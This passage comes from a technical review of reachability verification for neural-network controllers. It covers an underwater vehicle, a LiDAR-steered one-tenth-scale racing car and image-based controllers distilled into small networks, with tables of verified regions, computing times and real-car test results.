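Ruchkin and colleagues do not report the size of their verified region. Lu and colleagues later ran Verisig on a simpler model of the vehicle, with four states and a fixed speed. This model has no measurement error and therefore no *d*. They divided starting distances of 12 to 22 metres and headings of 10 to 30 degrees into 2,000 small regions and simulated 100 runs from each. They then adjusted the network's weights to repair failures while protecting the regions already verified.

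| Result | Regions before repair | Regions after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 141 | 173 |
| Not verified, no failure found | 963 | 1,661 |
| Failure found | 896 | 166 |

The failures were small even before the repair, which fixed most of them. In the failing regions, the worst run came too close to the pipe by an average of 0.24 metres. But the tool could still verify less than 9% of the regions.

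If an operator relied on the original proof and stopped the vehicle whenever it started outside the verified regions, at least half of the stops would probably be unnecessary, because about 52% of the excluded regions showed no failure in simulation. After the repair, 91% of the excluded regions showed no failure. The repair made the vehicle safer but the assumption less safety-relevant, because the proof covers few of the newly safe runs. Ruchkin and colleagues found a very different figure, 6%. The two studies use different models and starting ranges, and only the earlier one includes the stuck fin, so a low figure in one test is weak evidence of a low figure in another.

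Each region took 233 seconds on average, so all 2,000 would have taken about 130 hours on one processor. The researchers used 40. Adding *d* and dividing its range into eight parts would have raised the total to more than 1,000 processor hours, even if each proof had taken no longer.

### From the model to the simulator and the sea

*Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* measures how much the linear model differs from the simulator. The researchers trained four controllers on the model, then tested each in three-minute runs, 5,000 on the model and 300 in the simulator. They used a weaker requirement that lets the vehicle leave the permitted distances if it returns within a set time.

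For each controller, they estimated the safety margin that at least 90% of runs achieve. For three controllers, this margin was about 2 metres smaller in the simulator than in the model, but still positive. The fourth had a margin of 1.9 metres in the model and missed the requirement by 5.1 metres in the simulator.

The researchers also tried to bound the risk in the simulator by adding the difference between the two systems' runs to the risk in the model. For the four controllers, the largest differences ranged from 20.5 to 41.3, presumably mostly metres of position, while the permitted band is only 40 metres wide. The bounds were too loose to show that any of the controllers was safe, including the three that had positive margins in the simulator.

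The simulator is only a model of the sea, and *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* leaves the gap between simulation and reality to future work. The survey *Underwater Embodied Intelligence for Autonomous Robots* (2026) notes that rigorous stability proofs for systems with learned parts remain limited when the water's effects change over time and the vehicle cannot observe its full state.

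Researchers have tested learned controllers in water with a different vehicle, the BlueROV2. *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics* (2022) applies a method based on POLAR to a controller that steers the vehicle into a docking cage, in simulation and in a water tank. *Digital Twin Supervised Reinforcement Learning Framework for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2025) reports sea trials in a harbour in Marseille, where the vehicle had to avoid fixed obstacles that existed only in a virtual scene, to protect the hardware.

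## A racing car that steers by laser scanner

The networks for the mountain car and the underwater vehicle each receive two numbers per control cycle, but a network that steers by laser scanner may receive more than a thousand. A tool can verify the closed loop only if the engineer has equations for every one of these inputs. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested the limits of this approach on the F1/10 car, a one-tenth-scale racing car. Its network receives only a LiDAR scan. A LiDAR emits laser rays in many directions and measures the distance to the first obstacle on each.

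### A car with four states

The car drives through hallways that form a square, so every turn is a 90-degree right turn. Ten times per second, the network receives a scan and sets the steering angle δ, between −15 and 15 degrees. The model has four states: two position coordinates *x* and *y*, the speed *v* and the heading θ. With the constants that the researchers measured, the equations are:

- rate of change of *x* = *v* cos θ
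- rate of change of *y* = *v* sin θ
- rate of change of *v* = 1.633 (2.4 − *v*)
- rate of change of θ = *v* tan δ / 0.45

Two simplifications keep the model small. The throttle is constant, so the speed settles at 2.4 m/s, although the real car can reach about 18 m/s. The model also ignores the slip angle, which is the angle between the car's heading and its direction of travel. In the full equations, this angle is β = arctan(tan δ / 2), where δ is the steering angle, but most verification tools could not handle the arctangent, so the researchers set β to zero. They report that this made no significant difference to the model's predictions. The formula gives a β of 1 degree when the steering angle is 2 degrees but 7.6 degrees at full steering, so the simplification is least accurate in turns.

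At top speed and full steering, the car needs at least 1.1 seconds to turn 90 degrees. The network makes 11 decisions in that time, and the car travels 24 centimetres between decisions.

### From a small heading error to a large distance error

The full scanner has 1,081 rays, a quarter of a degree apart. Ivanov and colleagues found their unit unreliable beyond 5 metres, so in the model a ray that meets no wall within that distance returns 5 metres. For the other rays, trigonometry gives the reading. If the wall is at a perpendicular distance *d* and the ray makes an angle φ with the perpendicular, then

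reading = *d* / cos φ

When the heading changes by a small angle Δφ (in radians), the reading changes by about

(*d* sin φ / cos² φ) · Δφ = reading · tan φ · Δφ

The tangent grows without limit as φ approaches 90 degrees, the direction parallel to the wall. The following table applies the formula to a car in the middle of a hallway 1.5 metres wide (*d* = 0.75 metres) whose heading is uncertain by 1 degree either way.

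| Angle φ | Reading | Possible readings | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.75 m | 0.75 m | 0.0001 m |
| 60° | 1.50 m | 1.46 to 1.55 m | 0.09 m |
| 75° | 2.90 m | 2.72 to 3.10 m | 0.38 m |
| 80° | 4.32 m | 3.93 to 4.79 m | 0.86 m |

The scanner in this model is exact, so the uncertainty in its readings comes from the reachable set, which contains cars with slightly different headings. Because the reading is proportional to *d*, the same rays also magnify uncertainty in the car's sideways position. At 80 degrees, one centimetre in position becomes 5.8 centimetres in the reading. The tool has to compute the network's response to all these readings, and any overestimate of the range of steering angles adds to the uncertainty in the next heading.

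### More rays, more paths

The formula also depends on which wall the ray hits. Near a turn the ray could hit any of four walls, and the model determines which one by comparing the ray's direction with the directions of the corners. If a ray hits one wall from some states in the reachable set and another wall from others, the tool has to follow a separate path for each case.

A rough calculation shows why more rays make this more frequent. Ivanov and colleagues used only the rays within 115 degrees of straight ahead because of a hardware problem. With 21 rays, neighbours are 11.5 degrees apart. If the direction from the car to a corner is uncertain by 1 degree in total, the chance that a ray falls within that range is about 9%. It rises to 17% with 41 rays and 26% with 61. In a full scan, about four rays always fall within the range, and they can divide between the two walls in five ways.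 If this happened at every step, there would be nearly 10 million paths after one second of driving.

### The scaling test

The researchers trained the networks with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and its successor TD3. The reward was 10 points for each step without a crash and −100 for a crash. Outside the turns, they also subtracted 0.05δ² points per step, where δ is the steering angle in degrees. At full steering, this penalty exceeds the 10 points. It was meant to produce smooth steering, which is easier to verify. They avoided convolutional networks, although these are easier to train on large inputs, because existing verification tools would have had to unroll each convolutional layer into a very large ordinary one.

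The car starts somewhere in a range 20 centimetres wide in the middle of the hallway and drives for seven seconds, enough to take one turn. The researchers tried to prove that it never comes within 0.3 metres of a wall. Verisig was the only tool in which they could express the LiDAR model. They cut the starting range into pieces of 0.5 centimetres, and where the proof failed they tried 0.2 and then 0.1 centimetres. The table gives averages per piece, or the range of these averages where several controllers succeeded.

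| Training and hidden layers | Rays | Controllers verified | Paths | Seconds per piece | Network's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.3–2.0 | 4,126–5,652 | 8–9% |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.5–2.1 | 16,308–16,758 | 17% |
| TD3, 2 × 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 2.2–2.8 | 4,731–8,641 | 8–12% |
| TD3, 2 × 128 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.8–3.0 | 13,573–22,994 | 19–20% |
| TD3, 2 × 64 | 41 | 1 of 1, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 2.1 | 11,915 | 5% |
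| TD3, 2 × 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| TD3, 2 × 64 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |
| TD3, 2 × 128 | 61 | 0 of 1 | – | – | – |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the limit was about 40 rays. This estimate rests on a single controller, for which the researchers stopped two of the 100 pieces after 24 hours without a result. The limit also depends on details of the tool and its settings. The preprint (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2019) reports proofs for only seven of the twelve controllers with 21 rays, compared with ten in the published version.

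The low path counts come only from proofs that finished. The paper gives no counts for the setups that ran out of time, where paths are most likely to have multiplied. Smaller starting pieces also keep the count down, but they require more runs. For the 41-ray controller, 100 pieces at about 3.3 hours each take roughly 330 processor hours.

The researchers put the network's share of the computation time at roughly 10%, which matches the smaller networks, but the share was 17–20% for networks with 128 neurons per layer. Most of the time went into analyzing the car's motion and the scanner, so a faster method for analyzing only the network would have helped little.

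### Longer tracks, one segment at a time

A proof that covers seven seconds and one turn does not cover a full lap. Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, divided tracks into five kinds of segment: straights, 90-degree turns to either side and 120-degree turns to either side. They trained one network for each turn angle and another to predict from the scan which kind of segment the car is in. For each kind of segment, they proved that a car entering within a certain range of states leaves within a range that is safe for entering any other segment. Together, these proofs cover tracks of any length made of these segments.

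Their results also show that one more uncertain quantity can greatly increase computing time. At first, they assumed that the car switches segments at an exact point, so its entry position varied only sideways and 20 pieces per turn were enough. But the real controller acts only every tenth of a second, and the car may be up to 25 centimetres past the boundary by then. Covering this distance as well required 1,000 pieces per turn. For the 90-degree right turn, the average number of paths rose from 2.3 to 8.2 and the average time per piece from 2.2 to 5.8 hours, which raised the total from about 44 to 5,800 processor hours. Some pieces of the 120-degree turns had more than 70 paths and took over 60 hours, because a wide turn leaves more open space in which a ray can reach different walls.

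### Driving the real car

For the 2020 study, Ivanov and colleagues also drove the real car through a hallway with the same dimensions as the model. They first checked the scanner with the car standing still. When the rays came back, more than 90% of the readings were within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction. Some rays did not come back, because a shiny surface can deflect a ray, and the scanner then reports no obstacle in that direction.

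The researchers therefore tested each of the twelve 21-ray controllers with most of the reflective surfaces covered and again with all of them uncovered. Each controller made ten seven-second runs in each condition. The table shows the number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Controller | Proof completed | Surfaces covered | Surfaces uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 1 | yes | 9 | 0 |
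| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 2 | yes | 9 | 2 |
| DDPG, 2 × 64, no. 3 | no | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 1 | yes | 10 | 8 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 2 | yes | 7 | 4 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128, no. 3 | no | 9 | 0 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 1 | yes | 8 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 2 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 64, no. 3 | yes | 10 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 1 | yes | 9 | 9 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 2 | yes | 9 | 5 |
| TD3, 2 × 128, no. 3 | yes | 9 | 9 |

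With the surfaces covered, 109 of 120 runs (91%) were safe, and Ivanov and colleagues attribute the remaining crashes to reflections that they could not eliminate. With the surfaces uncovered, 72 runs (60%) were safe. (For the second of the larger TD3 networks, the preprint gives nine safe uncovered runs instead of five, which would raise the total to 76.)

In the covered hallway, the ten controllers with a completed proof were safe in 90 of 100 runs, and the two without one were safe in 19 of 20. The researchers say that verification correlates strongly with safe performance there, but these runs show only that the model describes the covered hallway fairly well, not that a completed proof separates good controllers from bad ones. The training algorithm predicted safety better. In the uncovered hallway, TD3 controllers were safe in 50 of 60 runs and DDPG controllers in 22 of 60, although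 the two groups were almost equal in the covered one.

By the definitions of Ruchkin and colleagues, all 240 runs lie outside the model because it contains no sensor error. Of these runs, 181 were safe, so the estimate of *e*₁ for these conditions is about 0.75. A model that allowed errors of 5 centimetres would contain many of the covered runs, but not the runs with reflections.

The reflections had a recognizable pattern, which Ivanov and colleagues imitated in simulation by removing five random rays near the turn. Four controllers that had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their uncovered runs were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of the simulated runs. The simulation ranked the controllers correctly but overestimated the safety of the worst one. The researchers then tried and failed to train a network that could cope with missing rays.

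### Separating the ideal scan from its errors

To extend the proof to the hallway with its shiny surfaces uncovered, an engineer has to include reflections in the measurement model. The positions and materials of all these surfaces are unknown, so the natural approach is to learn the reflections from recorded scans. *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers* describes a large generative network trained on the real drives to produce complete scans. The researchers compared the steering commands that six controllers gave for simulated and real scans. The distribution of commands was two to six times closer to the real one with generated scans than with ideal scans, while dropping five random rays for a whole run hardly improved the match. With ideal scans, at least 90% of each controller's runs kept more than the required distance from the walls, with 4 to 9 centimetres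 to spare. With generated scans, the same calculation gave a shortfall of 5 to 12 centimetres. But these figures come from 50,000 simulated runs per controller and scanner model, and the researchers did not attempt to enclose the generative network's outputs in a reachable set.

In *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Robey and colleagues (2023) looked for a learned model that Verisig could still handle. They kept the trigonometric formula as a canonical model, which gives the measurement under ideal conditions, and passed its output through a second model that adds the errors. This noise model can be small because it does not have to learn what a hallway looks like. An engineer can also combine the same canonical model with a different noise model for each building.

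The type of noise model depends on how the errors vary from state to state. Waite and colleagues call noise benign if it changes slowly as the state changes, even if it is large. For example, dim light alters every pixel of a camera image, but in much the same way wherever the car is. They call noise adversarial if it changes abruptly, as when a ray comes back from a metal door at one angle but not at a slightly different one. The name comes from the small, deliberate changes that can mislead an image classifier, although no adversary is involved here.

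Formally, noise is benign if, for every distance ε between two states, there is a bound on how much their noise can differ. As printed, this definition doesn't exclude reflections, because the bound could be the scanner's full range of 5 metres. The distinction makes sense only if the bound is small for nearby states.

### Why one continuous network adds unreal readings

Waite and colleagues model benign noise by training a generative network that turns an ideal image into a noisy one. They argue that the same method would fail for reflections, because a neural network's output is a continuous function of its input.

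Suppose a ray points at a metal door 1.5 metres away. The ray returns at angles up to 10 degrees, and the scanner reports about 1.5 metres. At larger angles the door deflects the ray, and the scanner reports 5 metres. Because the network is a continuous function, it must also output every value between these two. At some angle near 10 degrees it therefore outputs 3 metres, which the real scanner never reports there. The controller might then steer towards an opening that does not exist. If the reachable set includes that angle, the tool has to enclose this response, and the proof may fail even though the real car is safe.

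More training can make the transition steeper but cannot remove it. If the output rises from 1.5 to 5 metres within a tenth of a degree, its slope is 35 metres per degree, and a heading uncertainty of a tenth of a degree can produce every false reading in that range. With three such rays, the tool has to enclose every combination of three values between 1.5 and 5 metres.

Waite and colleagues therefore use a classifier, a network that predicts for each ray whether a surface deflects it. If it predicts deflection, the model replaces the ideal reading with 5 metres, and otherwise it keeps the ideal reading. When the reachable set allows either classification, the tool follows one path with the ideal reading and another with 5 metres, but none with values in between. This avoids unrealistic readings but adds branches, so three undecided rays can produce eight paths.

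### Learning where rays go missing

The classifier's training data came from 115 of the real drives in the earlier study. Those recordings contain scans but not the car's position, so Waite and colleagues estimated the position with a particle filter. They compared each recorded scan with the ideal scan for the estimated position and labelled a ray as deflected if the two scans differed on that ray by more than a threshold.

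They trained classifiers of five sizes. The control error in the table is the difference between the steering commands for modelled and real scans, relative to that difference for the largest network.

| Hidden layers | Scans with every ray classified correctly | Relative control error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 61% | 6.2 |
| 4 × 100 | 77% | 3.9 |
| 5 × 100 | 87% | 2.5 |
| 6 × 100 | 98% | 1.3 |
| 6 × 200 | 100% | 1 |

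The researchers trained networks of several sizes partly to find the largest one that Verisig could handle, and they used the five-layer network for the proof. Because of this limit, the proof relies on a noise model that gets at least one ray wrong in 13% of the scans. The error rates were measured on the training data, because 115 drives were too few to set some aside for testing.

As a partial substitute for a test, Waite and colleagues simulated the car with each noise model and compared the share of safe runs with that of the real car. For the five-layer model, the two shares differ by an average of about 15 percentage points over the twelve controllers. Some controllers agree closely, such as the second of the smaller TD3 networks, which was safe in 90% of real runs and 92% of simulated ones. Agreement is poor for the second of the larger DDPG networks, which was safe in 40% of real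 runs and 88% of simulated ones. The six-layer models do no better for that controller, so classifying every recorded ray correctly is not enough, because a simulated car soon reaches positions for which there are no recordings.

### A proof for the car with a denoiser

Even a perfect noise model would only have confirmed that the original controllers crash, so Waite and colleagues added a denoiser. This network has a single hidden layer of 100 neurons. It takes a scan with missing rays and estimates the ideal scan. The original controllers receive this estimate and need no retraining. In each control cycle of the model, the trigonometric formula produces an ideal scan, the classifier removes some rays, the denoiser fills them in, and the controller sets the steering angle.

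For the proof they chose the second of the smaller TD3 networks, which had passed the earlier verification. They describe all twelve controllers as verified, although the 2020 study's published results include two whose proofs did not finish. The starting range was again 20 centimetres wide, with the car pointing straight ahead. They set out to prove that the car does not crash and is well into the next hallway after seven seconds.

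Verisig proved this for the whole range, but only after the researchers had cut it into 8,236 pieces. Most were 0.025 millimetres wide, and the smallest was 0.001 millimetres. In the earlier study, 5-millimetre pieces had been enough for the same controller. On average, each piece took three hours and required the tool to follow 6.9 paths, up from 2.75 in the earlier study. The total is about 24,600 processor hours, or 11 days on a 95-core server with every core constantly busy. The earlier proof took about 90 processor hours. The tool and hardware also changed between the studies, so the factor of about 270 is only a rough measure of how much computation the noise model and the denoiser added.

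The new proof covers only the reflections that the classifier predicts. In the model, the same rays always go missing when the car is in a given position, so the proof does not cover a run in which a real surface deflects different rays. Waite and colleagues had not yet tested the denoiser on the real car, so they did not know how many of the earlier crashes it would have prevented.

### The mountain car seen through a camera

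For benign noise, Waite and colleagues returned to the mountain car and its original network. The network still receives the exact velocity, but the position now comes from an image. No formula gives the image for a position, so the canonical model is also a network here. The complete chain consists of:

- a canonical model with layers of 50 and 100 neurons, which turns a position into a grey image of 20 × 30 pixels
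- a noise model with one layer of 50 neurons, which changes the contrast or adds blur
- an estimator with three layers of 20 neurons, which turns the image back into a position
- the old controller

The training set had 82,000 images from 2,000 positions. The contrast images have 0.3 to 2 times the original contrast. The blurred images imitate fast driving by overlaying the original with fainter copies, shifted left and right by up to 0.3 units of position. To judge the noise models, the researchers compared the estimator's results for generated and true images. The difference never exceeded 0.09, or 5% of the range of positions.

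They proved that the car reaches the top with a reward of at least 90, first for any contrast in the range, then for any blur, and finally for both together. The table compares these proofs with the one for the racing car. Each total is the number of pieces times the average time.

| System | Pieces | Hours per piece | Network's share of the time | Paths | Total processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
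| Mountain car, contrast | 816 | 13.4 | 54% | 1.3 | 11,000 |
| Mountain car, blur | 2,057 | 17.4 | 48% | 1.0 | 35,700 |
| Mountain car, both | 1,272 | 17.1 | 54% | 1.4 | 21,700 |
| Racing car with denoiser | 8,236 | 3.0 | 42% | 6.9 | 24,600 |

The researchers verified every piece, but they split any that had not finished after 24 hours into five and started again. They ran the blur proofs on a different computer cluster, which accounts for part of the longer time. The original proofs for the same car, with exact sensors, had taken about three hours altogether. The equations of motion were the same, and the extra work came from the chain of networks, which took about half of the computing time, and from the range of contrasts or blurs that the tool had to enclose along with the positions.

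The proof covers a smaller range when contrast and blur are combined. The starting positions run from −0.55 to −0.4 instead of from −0.59 to −0.4, the contrast begins at 0.5 instead of 0.3, and the maximum blur is halved. Waite and colleagues had saved training by fitting the two noise models separately on ideal images, but chaining them gave poor images when both kinds of noise were strong. The longer chain also meant that each proof required more computation, and the controller itself is less robust near −0.59.

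### After the 40-ray limit

The 2020 study described a full scan of 1,081 rays as beyond existing tools, but a racing car may not need one. *Physics-Informed Reinforcement Learning of Spatial Density Velocity Potentials for Map-Free Racing* (2026) reports that 20 rays were too few for its controller, that more than 300 brought no improvement, and that its designers chose 170. Other researchers had raced in simulation with 20 rays and found no benefit in adding more. A verifier that could handle a few hundred rays might therefore be enough, though that is still several times as many as Verisig handled.

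Recent work on this car has mostly removed the rays from the calculation instead of increasing their number. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the scanner and the network that interprets it with a table. They divide the car's possible states into a finite number of cells. For each cell, they count how often the network gives each possible estimate of the car's state on recorded scans, and use these frequencies as probabilities. They make separate tables for straights, left turns and right turns. A standard program for probabilistic models then calculates how likely the car is to hit a wall or take too long on a segment, and matrix multiplication combines the segments into a track. Because the program works only with the table, the size of the network and the number of rays no longer matter.

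The result is a probability instead of a proof, and it depends on how well the table represents the errors. The model draws a new estimate from the table at every step, independently of the last one as long as the car stays in the same cell. Suppose a shiny door causes a wrong estimate in 20% of runs, and in those runs the error lasts for five steps. With a 20% error rate per step in the table, the probability of five wrong estimates in a row would be only 0.03%. If the car crashes only after five wrong estimates in a row, the calculation would greatly understate the danger. Smaller cells reduce this problem but need more recordings.

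Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, also keep the scanner out of the reachability analysis and represent it by statistical bounds on the error of the estimated state. To limit the growth in paths, their algorithm merges paths whose reachable sets overlap. Merging makes the sets larger, but it allowed them to verify systems that previously had too many paths.

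Others have used the 21-ray car to study checks during operation. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) tests a safety monitor on one of the smaller DDPG controllers from the 2020 study, using scans with three or five missing rays and scans with added noise. *Case Study* (2024) describes reachability analysis for a different robot, a Turtlebot that a network steers by LiDAR alone. The analysis runs while the robot is moving and uses a tool called POLAR-Express.

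*Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a car model with seven states instead of four. A grid could not hold the Hamilton-Jacobi value in seven dimensions, so the paper trains a network to approximate it. The car needed more computing time and data than a quadrotor with 13 states, because its motion and the shape of the track are more complicated. The learned value is an approximation, so, unlike an over-approximated reachable set, it does not guarantee safety by itself.

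*Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a test of such a learned value on a real car. A filter based on it corrected the commands of a deliberately weak controller whenever they would have led to danger. The car completed 10 laps at up to 1.5 m/s without a collision, while the same controller without the filter hit the track boundary three times in its first lap. The researchers measured the car's position with motion-capture cameras around the track because position estimates from the onboard LiDAR failed at higher speeds.

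## Image-based controllers approximated by small ones

When Waite and colleagues put a learned camera model into the mountain car's closed loop, verification became very slow. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) leave the camera out of the verified model. They train a small network to approximate the image-based controller's actions from the state, verify the closed loop with this network, and then enlarge the reachable sets to allow for the difference between the two controllers.

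### A small network that imitates a large one

The test systems are an inverted pendulum, the mountain car and a cart that balances a pole. The pendulum's image-based controller receives 64 × 64 pixels and the angular velocity, 4,097 numbers in all, and has ten convolutional layers. The small controller receives only the angle and the angular velocity, and has two layers of 20 neurons. Its weights, about 500 in total, are few enough for POLAR to enclose the network's outputs along with the pendulum's motion.

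Engineers call this kind of copying knowledge distillation. A small student network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large teacher network, often so that it can run on cheaper hardware. *Refactoring Neural Networks for Verification* (2019) uses distillation to produce networks that a verifier can handle. Geng and colleagues start the image-based system from random states, record the state and action at every step, and train the student to return the recorded action for each state.

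The teacher takes an image as input and the student takes the state, so each training image must be paired with the true state. The researchers suggest collecting this data in a test facility with extra position sensors or human annotators. They also assume that a given state always produces the same image. If the lighting changed, the teacher might choose different actions in the same state, and a student that sees only the state could not copy them all. This would increase the disagreement between the controllers and therefore the size of the enlarged sets.

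### Imitation error and the Lipschitz constant

A student that copies its teacher well can still be hard to verify. One reason is a large Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number *L* such that, for all states *s*₁ and *s*₂ in a region,

‖*c*(*s*₁) − *c*(*s*₂)‖ ≤ *L* · ‖*s*₁ − *s*₂‖

where *c* is the controller. If *L* is 2, states that are 0.1 apart lead to actions at most 0.2 apart. If *L* is 20, the actions can be 2 apart, which is the whole range from −1 to 1. With a small *L*, the surplus states in an over-approximated set therefore add less to the range of actions. *Cocktail* (2021), which also distils controllers, notes that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants are typically more robust and quicker to verify.

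But a low *L* limits what the student can copy. Suppose the teacher's action rises from −1 to 1 while the pendulum's angle grows by 0.05 radians. Copying this exactly takes an *L* of 40. If the student has an *L* of 10 and its action is 0 at the same angle as the teacher's, then when the angle has grown by another 0.025 radians, the teacher's action is 1 and the student's is at most 0.25.

Geng and colleagues reduce both the imitation error and the Lipschitz constant by gradient descent. At each training step, they compute the gradient *g_E* of the mean squared imitation error and the gradient *g_L* of the Lipschitz term. Each gradient points in the direction of weight change that would increase its quantity fastest.

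- If *g_E* · *g_L* > 0, they move the weights against the direction that bisects the angle between the gradients. This reduces both quantities.
- If *g_E* · *g_L* < 0, the gradients conflict and imitation takes priority. They remove the part of *g_E* that lies along *g_L*, and move the weights against the remainder, *g_E* − (*g_E* · *g_L* / ‖*g_L*‖²) *g_L*.

For example, let *g_E* = (1, 0) and *g_L* = (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, and subtracting the component of *g_E* along *g_L* leaves (0.64, 0.48), which is perpendicular to *g_L*. A small step of length *h* in the direction opposite to this remainder lowers the imitation error by 0.8*h* and leaves the Lipschitz term unchanged.

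When the gradients conflict, a step can still improve both quantities unless the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, although the paper describes this as impossible. In the example, a step against the bisector would lower both by about 0.45*h*. The rule gives up that improvement in the Lipschitz term so that the student imitates better.

Training stops when both quantities are below chosen thresholds or the time runs out.

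### Bounding the disagreement by conformal prediction

Even if the two controllers differ little on the training data, they might differ more in a new run. Finding the largest possible difference would require searching over images, which is impractical. Geng and colleagues instead use conformal prediction, a statistical method that computes a bound from sampled errors that holds for a new error with a chosen probability.

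They draw *k* starting states at random, usually uniformly, from a region. From each one they run both systems, one with the image-based controller and one with the student, and at every step measure the distance between the two systems' states as the sum of the absolute differences over all state variables. The largest distance at any step is that starting state's score.

Now suppose that somebody draws one more start in the same way. Ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to take any of the *k* + 1 places when all the scores are ranked. It is therefore no larger than the *r*-th smallest of the *k* recorded scores with a probability of *r*/(*k* + 1). To make this at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted error rate, the rule is

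*r* = ⌈(*k* + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 runs and an error rate of 5%, 61 · 0.95 = 57.95, so the bound β is the 58th smallest score. The probability that a new score respects it is 58/61, or about 95.1%.

The rule makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed, but a 95% bound needs at least 19 runs and a 99% bound at least 99. With 60 runs, a 99% bound would have to be the 61st smallest score, which doesn't exist, so the bound is set to infinity.

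### Enlarging the states or the actions

Trajectory inflation uses β directly. POLAR computes the student's reachable sets, and the tool adds a margin of β around each one. The pendulum's angle must lie between 0 and 0.35 radians after 30 steps. If the student's final set runs from 0.10 to 0.30 and β is 0.02, the enlarged set runs from 0.08 to 0.32, and verification succeeds. If β is 0.06, the enlarged set reaches 0.36, and verification fails.

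Action inflation bounds the difference between the controllers' actions instead. The score of a run is now the largest such difference at any step, and conformal prediction gives a bound γ on that score. At every step, the tool adds γ to the error interval of the student's output before it computes the next set. This added error passes through the equations of motion, so its effect depends on the system. Suppose that γ shifts the state by 0.02 per step. If differences between states halve at each step, the total shift never exceeds 0.04. If they grow by 20% per step, as they might for a pole about to fall, the total shift reaches 23.6 after 30 steps. With trajectory inflation, the added error does not accumulate this way, because the tool enlarges the sets only after computing them all.

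With action inflation, however, the enlarged sets must contain the run if the two controllers' actions for the current state never differ by more than γ. In the terms of Ruchkin and colleagues, this condition is a sufficient assumption, and conformal prediction estimates how often it holds. On a test vehicle with accurate position sensors, engineers could check the condition directly by running the student alongside the image-based controller.

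Taylor models keep track of the action that belongs to each state, so this argument works with them only if the two controllers are compared in the same state. The algorithm in the paper's appendix compares them this way. The definition in the main text compares the actions that the two controllers take in their own systems' states, which drift apart during a run. That comparison would be enough only if the tool used just the overall range of actions.

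A version of the paper that tests only two systems saves data by sampling individual state-image pairs. It needs at most 400 pairs per system, compared with 3,840 runs for trajectory inflation on the pendulum. But the bound holds with 95% probability for one random state, not for all the states of a run. If violations occurred independently at each step, only about 21% of 30-step runs would stay within the bound at every step. Scoring each run by its largest difference avoids this problem.

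### Splitting regions and retraining

The procedure starts with one student for all the starting states. In some parts of this region, simulated runs of the image-based system may succeed although the verification fails. The next step depends on the reason:

- If the disagreement bound exceeds a chosen limit, the student imitates the teacher too poorly. The researchers split the region, train a separate student for each part, and halve the permitted imitation error.
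- If the bound is within the limit but the student's own reachable set does not fit inside the target, the over-approximation is too loose. They keep the permitted imitation error and halve the permitted Lipschitz constant.

Geng and colleagues found that a lower Lipschitz threshold almost always made the student's reachable sets tighter. A lower threshold could also increase the disagreement, in which case the region needed further splitting and training. They stopped when another round brought little improvement or computing resources ran out.

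Smaller regions help because a single bound has to be large enough to cover the places where the student imitates worst. (Geng, Waite and colleagues later let conformal bounds vary with the state.) But every region needs its own sample of runs. At 60 runs per region, an 8 × 8 grid for the pendulum takes 3,840 runs. Dividing each of the cart-pole's four axes into five parts would create 625 regions and require 37,500 runs.

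The loop also introduces a statistical bias, because it accepts a student when the bound is low enough, and a bound may be low by luck. For the stated probability to hold, an engineer would have to draw fresh runs after the last round of training and calculate the final bounds from those.

### How much of the safe region the method verified

The table shows the share of the truly safe starting region that trajectory inflation verified. Geng and colleagues determined which starting states are safe by simulating the image-based system, so the safe region used for comparison is approximate.

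| System | States | Steps | One student | Several students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 30 | 46.6% | 79.4% |
| Mountain car | 2 | 60 | 72.2% | 72.1% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 20 | 72.3% | 74.5% |

Using several students instead of one helped greatly only on the pendulum. Its starting angles range from 0 to 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, so a single student has to imitate the teacher in very different situations. The cart-pole's four starting ranges are each at most 0.1 wide, so there is less to gain from dividing them.

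Loose reachable sets probably account for many of the remaining failures. The paper's appendix reports that the students' disagreement was so low that the sets looked the same before and after trajectory inflation. It also notes that the systems have narrow safety margins, so even slightly loose sets can cause a failure.

Safe starts that the method cannot verify cause false alarms for an operator. If 80 of every 100 pendulum starts are safe, the method verifies about 37 of them with one student, so 43 of the 63 unverified starts (68%) are safe. With several students, it verifies about 64, and 16 of the 36 unverified starts (45%) are safe. Training more students makes the assumption about the starting state more relevant to safety, although the system and its equations have not changed.

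### What the 95% guarantee covers

The bound β applies to one randomly drawn start. The student's run from that start certainly lies inside the student's reachable sets, and the image-based run stays within β of the student's run with a probability of at least 95%. These sets, enlarged by β, therefore contain the image-based run with at least that probability, provided that the runs used to compute β are a fresh random sample.

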